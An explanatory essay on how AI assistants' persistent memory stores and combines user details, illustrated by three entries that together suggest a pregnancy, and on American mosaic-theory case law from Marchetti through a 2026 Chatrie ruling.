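# What AI assistants should remember, combine and reveal: persistent memory and the legal problem of aggregated records

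## What do AI assistants remember, and why does the whole record matter?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. The model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, and when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, every new chat started without any information from earlier ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since given their assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) persistent memory, which is information about a user that the assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones.

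Persistent memory is convenient because a user has to explain a job or a diet only once. But months of chats leave a record of many small facts, and anyone who reads them together may learn something the user never told the assistant. American courts have argued for decades about the same problem in other kinds of records. The debate is over mosaic theory, the view that a collection of records can deserve protection that no single record has.

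### How a remark becomes a memory

Suppose a user asks for help with a birthday dinner and mentions in passing that they have stopped drinking alcohol. Products differ in the details of what happens next, but the sequence is roughly the same.

During the chat or soon after it, the system picks out what seems worth keeping and writes it to a store attached to the user's account. It may write a memory entry, a single item such as "has stopped drinking alcohol", or revise a profile summary, a running description of the user that draws on many past conversations. Claude has moved from the second method towards the first. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a small number of organisations still have the older memory, which rebuilds one summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. The current version writes short topic files during the chat.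 In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and the next conversation starts with the new date.

Later conversations change what the assistant has stored. If the user starts drinking again, the entry about not drinking should be deleted or at least dated. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that the system continually updates, so what it holds about a person can change without the person asking. An update can also combine two remarks from chats months apart in the same paragraph of a profile summary, so that they are already linked regardless of what anyone asks later.

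When the user opens a new chat, a step called retrieval selects stored items and adds them to the model's input with the new request. Selection is necessary because a long history holds far more text than a model can usefully read for one question. Many systems convert the request and each stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar lists, and then select the passages closest to the request. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for context when it is likely to improve the answer. When Claude searches old chats, the search appears as a visible step in the conversation.

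The model then reads the retrieved items as text, along with the rest of its input. This step is probably the most important one for privacy, because the model can draw on any of the items, singly or together. Nobody has to build a separate component for drawing conclusions about users, since a model that can connect two sentences in a document can also connect two memory entries in its input.

### Four kinds of memory

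Saved entries are the simplest kind of memory. The system may write them at the user's request or unprompted. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don’t own a car" as an example request. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chat history, so an entry can remain after the chat it came from is deleted.

Profile summaries compress more and are harder for users to check. Google began rolling one out for Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found that it sorts personal details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets users edit or delete them. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary is a high-level view and may omit details the assistant can still use, so a user who finds nothing alarming in it has still not read the whole record.

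An assistant with searchable chat history searches past conversations for relevant details, even if the user never marked anything to be saved. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. There is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference this way.

Connected sources add material that the user never told the assistant. In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which links Gemini to a user's other Google services. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) lists Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and Google's help pages add Calendar and Drive. To link Photos, the user must turn on face grouping and pick out their own face. Google promises insights about the user's relationships and "people in your world", so the record also covers people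 who may never have opened Gemini.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | Saved memories, an explicit list | Topics, which Claude writes during chats or on request | Instructions that the user asks Gemini to save |
| Profile summary | Memory summary, continually updated | Only in the older version of memory | Memory summary, sorted by category |
| Chat history | Draws on relevant past chats | Search of past chats, on paid plans | Draws on past chats |
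| Connected sources | Library files and apps such as Gmail | Personal Finance accounts, whose chats Anthropic designed memory to leave out | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search and YouTube |

Assistants increasingly use these stores outside the chat window. When Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating longer tasks, runs in the cloud, it shares one memory with ordinary Claude chat. 9to5Google (2026) found that Gemini's voice mode could refer to earlier typed conversations. A remark made in one setting can therefore surface in another that feels quite different to the user.

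### Defaults and temporary chats

Default settings largely determine what an assistant remembers about people who never open the settings page. Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, both free and paid. In most business organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, it is also on by default for each member. In older ones, it stays off until the member turns it on.

Google began rolling out Gemini's use of past chats to free users worldwide in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Google described the setting as on by default when extending it to all users in Canada. That may not be the default everywhere, since Google names consent as its legal basis for Memory under EU and UK data protection law. Personal Intelligence stays off until the user opts in, as Engadget's *Gemini can now pull context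 the rest of your Google apps* noted at its launch. OpenAI documents ChatGPT's memory switches at length but states no default for personal accounts. In its healthcare and regulated enterprise workspaces, the continually updated version of memory is off by default.

The companies differ more sharply over sensitive subjects. By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, religious belief, politics or gender identity. Users can lift that restriction, but government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status stay out of memory even if they ask. Google, by contrast, tells users in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from their chats to personalise answers. OpenAI also says that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it.

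All three companies offer a temporary mode, but the terms differ. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but the user chooses at the start whether it can read existing ones, and saving the chat turns it into a regular chat that memory can use. Claude's incognito chats stay out of both history and memory, but Anthropic still keeps them for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours. It applied the same period to chats held with history switched off, but announced in November 2026 that it would keep those for about two months. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that the change would arrive within weeks.

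Some of the lighter controls stop an assistant from reading its memory but not from recording the chat. If a Gemini user turns off Personal Intelligence for one chat, the answers in that chat are not personalised, but Google may still save the chat and use it to personalise a later one. Claude users can turn memory off for a single chat, which stops Claude from reading or writing memory entries, but the chat stays in their history, where a search from another conversation can find it. A user who wanted to keep a medical question out of the record altogether would need the incognito mode.

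### Memory and training

Memory and training raise different problems, though people often confuse them. Training uses text from a great many people to adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Everyone then uses the adjusted model. Memory is text stored for one account. The system adds it to the model's input when that account's owner asks for something, without changing the model.

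At least in principle, a user can have either memory or model training without the other. In ChatGPT, turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting leaves memory working. While the setting is on, though, OpenAI may use remembered information, as well as chats, to improve its models.

Google tied memory and training together more tightly until late 2026. Gemini's memory summary and Personal Intelligence both required a setting called Keep activity, which also let Google use the saved chats for training and show a subset of them to human reviewers. The change that McNeal reported lets users keep their history and refuse training. Reports conflict on the default settings. The anoni.net community (2026) found in *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* that Keep activity was on by default for adults, based on Google's help pages of 8 November. Nine days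 later, McNeal reported that both history and training were off by default. They may be describing different versions of the settings.

Opting out of training does not delete the stored memories. A company could promise never to train on users' words and still keep a detailed file on each user for the model to read.

### Three harmless entries

Suppose that the store of the user who was planning the birthday dinner comes to hold these three entries, from three separate conversations:

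- The user has stopped drinking alcohol.
- The user wants recipes without soft cheese or raw fish.
- The user has a hospital appointment every fourth Tuesday.

Read together, the entries suggest a pregnancy fairly strongly, although none of them mentions one. Doctors commonly advise pregnant women to avoid alcohol, certain soft cheeses and raw fish, and check-ups in the earlier months are often about four weeks apart. Each entry on its own could have another explanation, since people give up alcohol for many reasons, many people dislike raw fish, and a regular hospital visit might be for physiotherapy. Concluding that the user may be pregnant is a cross-session inference, a conclusion that follows from several conversations together but from none of them alone. Aggregation makes it possible by bringing together separate records about one person so that they can be read as a whole.

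The inference could also be wrong. A patient who gets an immune-suppressing infusion every four weeks may have had much the same advice about food and drink, and would leave the same three entries. This is little reassurance, because an assistant that guessed pregnancy would be wrong about the user's health, and one that guessed correctly would have inferred an illness the user had not mentioned.

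A filter for sensitive topics would catch only part of this. Anthropic's example of a sensitive item is a gluten allergy, which Claude remembers for recipes only if the user has allowed such topics. By that standard, the hospital appointment would probably count as health information and be left out. But a request for recipes without soft cheese looks like a matter of taste, and giving up alcohol could look like a lifestyle preference. The filter checks each item as it arrives, and the pregnancy does not appear in any single item. In a product with a linked calendar, the appointment could also enter the record without the user mentioning it in a chat.

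Which of the three entries the system retrieves depends on the task. For a dinner menu, it would probably retrieve the first two but not the appointment. A request to plan a week away gives it a reason to retrieve all three, since the plan depends on both what the user eats and which Tuesdays are free. The system might also combine the entries earlier, when it revises a profile summary. Google says that Gemini uses past chats to generate "personalised insights", a phrase broad enough to cover conclusions as well as facts. If a system wrote "may be pregnant" into its summary, the guess would be stored as a separate item and could remain after all three entries behind it were deleted.

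### Retaining, combining and revealing

The question of how much an assistant should know involves three separate decisions, which come at different points in the process and need different controls.

Retaining is the decision to keep an item at all. Temporary chats and Claude's restriction on sensitive topics both limit what is retained. They suit facts that are dangerous on their own, such as an identity number. They help much less with the recipe preference, which is harmless on its own and presumably something the user wants the assistant to keep.

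An assistant that has kept all three entries does not have to read them together. Combining items means deciding to put them in the same summary or the same input, and some products already let users keep items separate. ChatGPT offers project-only memory, which lets chats inside a project refer to each other but shares nothing between them and chats outside it. A user who discussed hospital matters in such a project and cooking outside it would keep the appointment out of the chats about recipes. Claude's projects are less separate by default. Each has its own memory, but Claude can also use that memory in chats outside the project unless the user turns off a setting called "Use account memory".

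Revealing concerns what leaves the system and who receives it. The recipient may be the user, a colleague looking at a shared screen, the addressee of an email that the assistant drafts, or another company's computer. ChatGPT can use remembered details to word a web search, and OpenAI gives the example of dietary preferences in a restaurant search. A query could therefore reveal to a search provider that the user avoids alcohol and raw fish, without the user having typed either. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control acts almost entirely at this stage, because it reduces future references to a piece of information but deletes nothing from the original source.

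Making one of these decisions well does not settle the others. If the user asks which painkiller to take for a headache, an assistant that has combined the three entries can suggest checking with a pharmacist first, without saying why. That is sound advice whether the user is pregnant or taking immune-suppressing drugs. But if the assistant revealed the combined information in a draft email to the user's manager about Tuesday absences, the employer would learn of a pregnancy that the user had not mentioned even to the assistant.

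## How did courts come to treat a collection of records as more than its parts?

American judges first accepted in cases about government secrets that harmless pieces of information can be harmful when combined. The government made this argument to keep records from the public. Judges later used the same reasoning to protect private people, first against the release of a compiled record and then against police tracking. They had to explain what a collection adds to its parts, and critics showed how hard it is to turn that explanation into a rule.

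### The argument for secrecy

Victor Marchetti, who resigned from the CIA in 1969, had signed a promise not to reveal classified information. After he sent a publisher the outline of a book about his own experiences, the government sued to make him submit his writing to the CIA before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), Chief Judge Haynsworth ruled that the agency could block material that was classified and not already public. He added that judges should not review the classification itself, because an item that looks trivial to an outsider may be "of great moment to one who has a broad view of the scene", and judges lack that view.

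The court that introduced the idea also concluded that judges should not review classification decisions. Judge Craven agreed with the rest of the ruling but rejected that conclusion. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and put a heavy burden on anyone challenging it, but he would still have allowed courts to review it.

The mosaic image comes from a surveillance case. Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, for intercepting their international messages without warrants. The NSA had scanned huge volumes of traffic by computer, using "watchlists" that over time included about 1,200 Americans. But the government refused to confirm or deny that it had intercepted any particular plaintiff's messages, and the plaintiffs could not prove their case without that information.

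In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), Judge Robb upheld the government's refusal to say whose messages the NSA had intercepted. A foreign government that had been in touch with several of the plaintiffs could use that information to work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. Robb wrote that intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair, and that courts owed the government "utmost deference" on such questions. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that the state secrets privilege had become a shield for unlawful behaviour. The government had already disclosed a good deal about the programme, and he thought Robb's panel had taken its secret affidavits at face value.

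The Supreme Court approved this kind of reasoning in CIA v. Sims (1985). The requesters sought the names of people and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. They filed under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. The Court let the agency withhold the institutions' names as well as the researchers', because a knowledgeable observer who learned where a project took place could often deduce who had run it. The Court largely left it to the agency's director to assess that risk.

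David Pozen reviewed these cases in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. He found that only one court on record had rejected an agency's mosaic argument in a FOIA case in over thirty years. He thought the more speculative versions of the argument were impossible to disprove. A judge cannot rule out the danger if the agency does not have to say which other pieces an adversary holds. The government relied on the argument again after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when it refused to name hundreds of people it had detained. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that a full list could give terrorists a composite picture of the investigation.

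Pozen's criticism weakens some mosaic arguments more than others. Robb described an observer, what that observer would already know and what they could then conclude, so a reader can judge whether the inference works. A claim that an item might reveal something when combined with unspecified others gives a judge nothing to check, and it would justify withholding almost anything. The pregnancy example in the previous section can be checked because it names the three entries and the conclusion someone could draw from them.

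### A criminal record in one place

In 1989 the same reasoning helped a private individual. A television reporter and an association of journalists had asked the FBI for its rap sheet on Charles Medico, whose family company had alleged links to organised crime. A rap sheet is a list of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences, which the FBI compiles from reports by police forces across the country. The journalists argued that Medico had little or no privacy interest in the list because many of the events on such lists are already public in some courthouse or police station.

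In U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Supreme Court disagreed and ruled unanimously against releasing the rap sheet. Justice Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records scattered among courthouses around the country and a computerised summary in one place. Scattered records are hard to find, and he called the protection this gives them "practical obscurity". Stevens also pointed out that computers keep information people would otherwise forget. The FBI, for example, kept rap sheets until their subjects reached the age of 80.

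The privacy that practical obscurity provides disappears when records become easy to search, even if nobody publishes a new fact. The ruling was also narrow. It interpreted a FOIA exemption that weighs privacy against the public's interest in what the government is doing. It restricted revealing rap sheets but did not stop the FBI from combining records into them or using them.

### A month of driving

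Police tracking raised a different legal question, which was whether it counted as a "search". The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Under a test that courts took from Katz v. United States (1967), police carry out a search when they violate a person's "reasonable expectation of privacy", meaning one that society is prepared to recognise as reasonable. Opening someone's luggage is a search, but watching someone walk down a public street is not, so the police can do that without giving a reason. For many searches they need a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause, roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

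In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), the law professor Orin Kerr explained that courts traditionally applied this test to one step at a time, which he calls the sequential approach. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court considers the moving and the writing separately. If neither step is a search, the Fourth Amendment does not apply, however much the officer has learned.

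The challenge to it came from a drug case. Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of running a cocaine ring, and got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his wife's Jeep. The warrant required them to install it within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. They installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so they had to defend the tracking as if they had no warrant. The device recorded the car's position to within 50 to 100 feet for 28 days and produced more than 2,000 pages of data, which linked Jones to a house where investigators found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

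The trial judge admitted most of this evidence under United States v. Knotts (1983), which had allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper because anyone on the road could see where it went. In United States v. Maynard (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed Jones's conviction. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that passers-by might see any one of Jones's trips, but the chance of a stranger seeing all of them was "essentially nil", so the month of travel as a whole was not exposed to the public. The record of the month also revealed what no single trip could, such as habits, the order of events, and places a person never goes.

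Ginsburg gave an example close to the pregnancy inference in the previous section. He wrote that a single trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but the trip means something else if she visits a baby supply shop a few weeks later. He also cited the rap-sheet decision and the government's own mosaic argument from the secrecy cases. On the day the opinion came out, Kerr named Ginsburg's approach the "mosaic theory" of the Fourth Amendment on a law blog.

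Ginsburg did not persuade all of his colleagues. Judge Sentelle wrote that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". Paul Rosenzweig quoted the line in Lawfare, a website on national security law, while defending the mosaic theory. Sentelle was adding up legal protection. The same arithmetic would be wrong for information, because records of two visits together show their order, which neither shows alone. But a judge can accept that a month of trips reveals a great deal and still find no rule against learning it. Sentelle himself had written the 2003 opinion that let the government withhold the detainees' names. Kerr similarly agrees that combining many pieces lets the police discover intimate details, but notes that courts used to regard this as good police work.

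### Five justices in Jones

When the case reached the Supreme Court as United States v. Jones (2012), all nine justices agreed that there had been a search. Five of them, in an opinion by Justice Scalia, reached that conclusion because the police had physically attached the device to the car, so they did not have to decide how much tracking is too much. But five justices, including one who had joined Scalia's opinion, signed concurring opinions suggesting that the length of the tracking mattered in itself.

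Justice Alito, writing for four justices, asked what society expects of the police. He thought people had assumed that, for most crimes, officers would not and mostly could not record a car's every movement for weeks. He accepted short-term tracking and considered four weeks too long, but did not say where the line fell. An "extraordinary" offence might justify longer tracking.

Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". She also agreed with Alito about longer tracking, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012) quoted on the day of the ruling. She was concerned about the power that the aggregated record gives the government. Alito's test depends more on whether the tracking would surprise people,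 so its protection could weaken as they get used to being tracked constantly.

Two years later, in Riley v. California (2014), the Court required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of someone they have arrested. Aggregation was one of Chief Justice Roberts's reasons. A phone holds an address, a prescription, a bank statement and a video, which together reveal much more than any one of them does alone. The Court did not need the mosaic theory, since looking through a phone is a search even if the officer reads only one message. But this mix of records resembles an assistant's memory more closely than a series of car positions does.

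### Carpenter and the Baltimore planes

Carpenter v. United States (2018) concerned records that a company already held. The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in robberies of electronics and phone shops in Michigan and Ohio. Phone companies log which cell tower a phone connects to, and prosecutors obtained Carpenter's logs with court orders that required less than probable cause. They sought 152 days of records under one order and received 127, then sought seven days under another and received two. The government received 12,898 location points, about 101 a day, and used them to place his phone near four of the robberies.

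Roberts, writing for a majority of five, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements. He declined to apply the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business (the next section covers that doctrine and what the Court did to it in 2026). He reasoned that a phone logs its location without the user doing anything beyond carrying it, and that carrying one is indispensable to modern life. He also stressed that the companies kept the logs for up to five years, so the police could retrace the movements of someone nobody had suspected at the time.

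The government replied that tower records revealed little because they placed a phone only within a fairly large area. Roberts answered that investigators could combine them with other information to deduce a detailed log of Carpenter's movements, and that the need for inference did not take the records outside the Fourth Amendment. This part of the opinion may matter most for inferences an assistant draws across sessions. If only explicit statements counted, a record from which anyone could deduce a pregnancy would be treated as harmless unless it mentioned the pregnancy.

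The Court ruled narrowly on duration. It held that obtaining seven days of tower records was a search and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period might not be. The number comes from the shorter of the two orders, and the opinion does not explain why a week should matter. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) illustrates the theory with the easy contrast between tracking a car for three months and for three minutes, but the Court has never had to decide where between those two periods tracking becomes a search.

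In Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department (2021), a federal appeals court applied Carpenter to the surveillance of an entire city. During a six-month trial in 2020, a contractor flew planes over Baltimore for at least 40 hours a week, weather permitting, and photographed about 90 per cent of the city once a second. People appeared as dots, and after a serious crime analysts could follow the dots near the scene backwards and forwards in time. The contractor kept the images for 45 days, or longer if investigators needed them. A community group sued to stop the programme.

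The city argued that the images showed people only as unidentified dots and that the planes did not fly at night, so the police could follow someone for a few hours at most. The court ruled against the city by eight votes to seven. Chief Judge Gregory reasoned that people's days tend to start and end at home, and that police could use this, together with street cameras and other records, to identify the dots and resume tracking them the next day. He held that the police conducted a search when they accessed the data, because it let them deduce private facts from a person's movements as a whole. Judge Wilkinson, in dissent, considered the images too limited to support that conclusion. The city had already ended the programme and deleted most of the data by the time of the ruling.

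The Baltimore case is probably the closest of these to persistent memory, because the contractor collected everything first and the police decided later what to look for. The judges also disagreed about capability: Gregory judged the system largely by what a person with access could learn from it, while Wilkinson gave more weight to what the city had designed it to do.

### Kerr's questions

Kerr published his critique six years before Carpenter, and it remains the most thorough case against the theory. He shares its aim, and thinks courts should adjust the law to restore the earlier balance when technology gives the police much greater powers. But he objects to doing so with "mosaic searches", sets of police actions that count as a search only in combination.

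Judges would need a standard, and the opinions in Maynard and Jones offered three. Ginsburg asked what a stranger might see, Alito what the public expects of the police, and Sotomayor what the government could learn at will. Judges would also need to decide whether the search takes place when an agency collects the records, combines them in a database, or analyses them. Fourth Amendment law had traditionally regulated the collection of information but not what happened to it afterwards. Kerr also asked what follows if a private company assembles the record and the government only reads it, since the amendment restricts only the government and people acting for it.

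Limiting how long police may track someone raises several questions. A tracker might switch on for one hour a day over 28 days, which could count as 28 days of tracking or 28 hours. If the limit were seven days, police might track someone for five days, stop, and return a few years later for three more. A court would have to decide whether the first five still counted. A limit measured in days would also protect people very unequally, because a week of tracking reveals much more about someone who drives all day than about someone who hardly uses their car.

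Courts would then have to decide which records to group. Investigators had followed Jones with a tracker, with tower records and in person. Suppose again that seven days of GPS tracking is a search, and the police use GPS for six days, tower records for three and an officer in a car for one. Kerr asks whether that counts as ten days of tracking or six. The same problem arises when state police track someone for five days and federal agents do so for another five, perhaps without knowing about each other. Kerr also asks why the theory should cover only location data, since card statements, email addresses and visited websites can also reveal a picture of someone's life.

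Even if a court finds that a mosaic search took place, it must still decide whether the search was reasonable. The answer usually depends on the place searched. Searching a home generally requires a warrant, while searching a car requires probable cause but no warrant. A mosaic search has no single place. Warrants must also describe the place and the things officers will look for, to keep searches narrow, but a mosaic search counts as a search because it is broad. It is also unclear what the police would need probable cause to believe. In 2011 a Maryland magistrate refused a warrant to track a fugitive because his location was not itself evidence of a crime, even though the tracking would probably have found him.

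The last questions concern the remedy. Courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search. If the limit is seven days and the police track a suspect for ten, a judge could exclude the evidence from all ten days or only the last three. Evidence from the second day is especially awkward because collecting it was lawful at the time. In a Michigan heroin case, three conspirators had shared three cars. The police tracked one car for two months and another for two days, and it was hard to say which conspirator could object to which tracking. Kerr also expected many defendants to win the argument but still have the evidence used against them, because judges usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith, and an officer who exceeds a limit that no court has set will nearly always have acted in good faith.

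Kerr made three general arguments against the theory. The technology would be obsolete before courts settled these questions. Tests based on expectations would depend on people's beliefs about surveillance, many of which come from television. And legislators, who can set arbitrary limits and revise them, might leave the problem alone if they thought judges were handling it. Kerr admitted that he had little evidence for this last prediction. He preferred that courts treat a technique either as never a search, leaving legislators to regulate it, or as always a search, as the Supreme Court had done with telephone bugging in Katz.

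### What defenders reply

The early replies had little substance. One group of scholars wrote that resolving such puzzles "is why we have judges", and law professors observed in a Jones brief that judges already apply vague standards elsewhere in Fourth Amendment law. Kerr fairly answered that trusting judges does not resolve the puzzles. Christopher Slobogin drafted a model statute with different requirements for different lengths of surveillance, using limits such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. His draft shows that it is possible to set specific limits, but he offered it as legislation, which supports Kerr's view that legislatures should set them.

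Other defenders questioned whether Kerr's two rules would work any better. If tracking a car is never a search, the police can follow everyone all the time, since computers have removed the labor and cost that used to protect people without any help from judges. If it is always a search, following one car to one address with a beeper requires the same justification as a month of surveillance. Rosenzweig made this argument before Carpenter about company records, saying courts would have to protect either all of them or none. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, acknowledged the force of Kerr's objections to Maynard but expected some kind of mosaic view to become necessary anyway.

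A more direct reply is to stop judging surveillance by how long it lasts. Gray and Citron (2013) examined the theory's weaknesses and promise in *A Shattered Looking Glass*. In related work, they proposed that judges ask whether a technology is capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance, and regulate its use if so. Judges would then not have to decide whether an hour a day for 28 days is a long time. Paul Ohm similarly reads Carpenter as a test of how sensitive the records are, how much they cover and whether people can realistically avoid creating them.

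These proposals deal fairly well with duration, and they also weaken the objection about television. Ginsburg and Alito relied on what people expect, but Roberts relied mostly on the nature of the records, which a judge can examine without guessing at public opinion. The proposals help much less with grouping. A judge can ask what a GPS tracker can do, but card statements, web searches and a few tower records may come from separate, ordinary sources, and the combination is what makes them revealing. An assistant's memory draws on this kind of mixture.

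Later cases support much of what Kerr said about remedies and line-drawing. The Supreme Court ruled in Carpenter's favour, but a lower court then upheld his conviction in 2019 because the agents had acted in good faith. Judges applying the same precedents have also disagreed about cameras fixed outside people's homes. In 2018 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that police had not conducted a search when they used a camera on a neighbouring property to watch a man's backyard, since the camera did not follow him anywhere else. The next year, a judge in Massachusetts ruled that police had conducted a search by using a camera on a utility pole for about eight months, partly because officers could zoom in and search the footage. An appeals court reversed that ruling. When six of its judges reconsidered the case in 2022, they agreed to admit the footage but split three to three on whether there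 had been a search.

Kerr (2026) still rejects the theory. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, filed with the Supreme Court in Chatrie v. United States, he wrote that fifteen years of experience had shown it to be impossible to apply coherently. If a week of records is a search, he asked, can the police request six days and 23 hours, and then do it again? A more basic difficulty, he wrote, is that "the invasiveness of new facts always depends on what else we know". A hospital appointment every fourth Tuesday reveals little to a stranger and much more to someone who already knows about the alcohol and the soft cheese. Police often cannot predict what a new record will reveal when added to the rest of a file, but a company that keeps a user's memory entries in one store can at least check what is already there.

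## What did the Supreme Court change in 2026, and does the ruling cover an assistant's memory?

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from a company, even if the records cover only two hours. The case did not involve an AI assistant. But the justices had to decide whether people keep their privacy in a detailed record that a company holds for them, and an assistant's memory is such a record.

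### The robbery and the warrant

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a nearby church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police learned nothing else. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones that were inside a chosen area at a chosen time. The warrant went to Google and covered a circle with a 150-metre radius. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

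Google could answer them because of a feature called Location History, which over 500 million people had turned on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when the phone was not in use. It could locate the phone to within about 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on.

Google disclosed the data in three stages. It first gave the police anonymous records of the 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, inside and outside the circle. The officers then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential district right afterward.

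The lower courts disagreed on whether this was a search. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the federal appeals court then held that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily given the data to Google. When the full appeals court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on the question.

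### Why two hours was enough

Carpenter had protected seven days of cell tower records but did not decide whether shorter periods were protected. In Chatrie the government asked the Court to leave short periods unprotected, arguing that a couple of hours of movement reveals little about someone's life and that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went.

Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, answered that one trip can be private by itself. She cited examples from Justice Sotomayor's opinion in Jones, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic and a criminal defence lawyer. A geofence adds to the problem because officers can draw one around the clinic or a political rally and see who turns up. A single entry in an assistant's memory can also be private. The three entries in the pregnancy example are revealing only in combination, but an entry recording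 that the user asked how to find a divorce lawyer is revealing by itself.

She argued more broadly that the Fourth Amendment applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". In earlier cases the Court had found a search when police pointed a heat sensor at a house and learned nothing intimate, and, in Katz, when they recorded only 18 minutes of telephone calls. Officers cannot know beforehand what they will find, so whether they are searching cannot depend on how much they find. The government had weakened its position at the hearing, where its lawyer conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search but added that Chatrie had not gone home.

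This argument is incomplete. The Court had already protected houses and telephone calls when it said that small intrusions count. Here, the government claimed that short-term location records fall outside the amendment altogether, as a car's movements on public roads did in Knotts. Justice Gorsuch pressed the point in a separate opinion, asking why an hour or two of digital tracking invades Chatrie's privacy when an officer following him for the same time would not. Kagan replied that the beeper in Knotts was a crude aid to following a car on public roads, whereas a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices with its owner. That is a reason to protect phone location records as a category, and once a court accepts it, the rule about small intrusions follows easily enough.

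Kagan also thought a time limit would be unworkable. In a footnote, she asked whether the limit would be two hours, six hours, a day or six days. If it were six hours, she asked, could an officer request records from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12.30 to 6.30 p.m.? Would the limit double if state and federal officers were both investigating? Kerr had been asking very similar questions since 2012. Justice Alito, in dissent, did not deny that the questions were hard, but blamed Carpenter for creating the problem.

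The remaining reason is that Location History let officials look back over every location a phone had recorded and pick the hours that interested them. With hindsight, an investigator may want only two well-chosen hours, so Kagan regarded the ability to choose them as a practical benefit to the government and hardly a limit on its power. She worried that the government could reach all of a person's movements in a "virtual panopticon", a term that comes from the design for a prison whose guards can see every inmate without being seen.

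### Two readings of the ruling

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, says the ruling "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory. If two hours of records is already enough, judges no longer have to decide when a collection has grown large enough to deserve protection. This seems right for phone location records. The Court now always treats the technique as a search, which is one of the two clear rules Kerr had preferred to the mosaic theory.

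Others emphasise the database that the police can search. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, advised its members that a time limit does not constrain police who can choose the time and place from an all-encompassing database. On this reading, the Court still cares about aggregation, but gives more weight to what the company has already compiled and the police could reach than to how much they took. That would matter a great deal for persistent memory, because a request for one entry would be a request to select from years of records about someone's life.

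The opinion supports the second reading only in part. Kagan wrote that the archive makes her approach "all the more" sensible, which suggests she would have come to the same result without it. Reach also cannot be the whole test. A bank keeps years of records on every customer, and an investigator can pick out a single day, yet the Court did not change its old rule on bank records.

The two readings fit together better if the Court is answering two questions in order. A judge first asks whether a kind of record deserves protection, and the size and detail of the archive matter to that question. Kagan compared Carpenter's 101 location points a day with the 720 that Location History typically recorded, and stressed that police could search back through either. If the kind of record does deserve protection, the amount police take in a particular case no longer matters. Aggregation therefore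 still helps decide which records are protected, but judges no longer have to measure it case by case.

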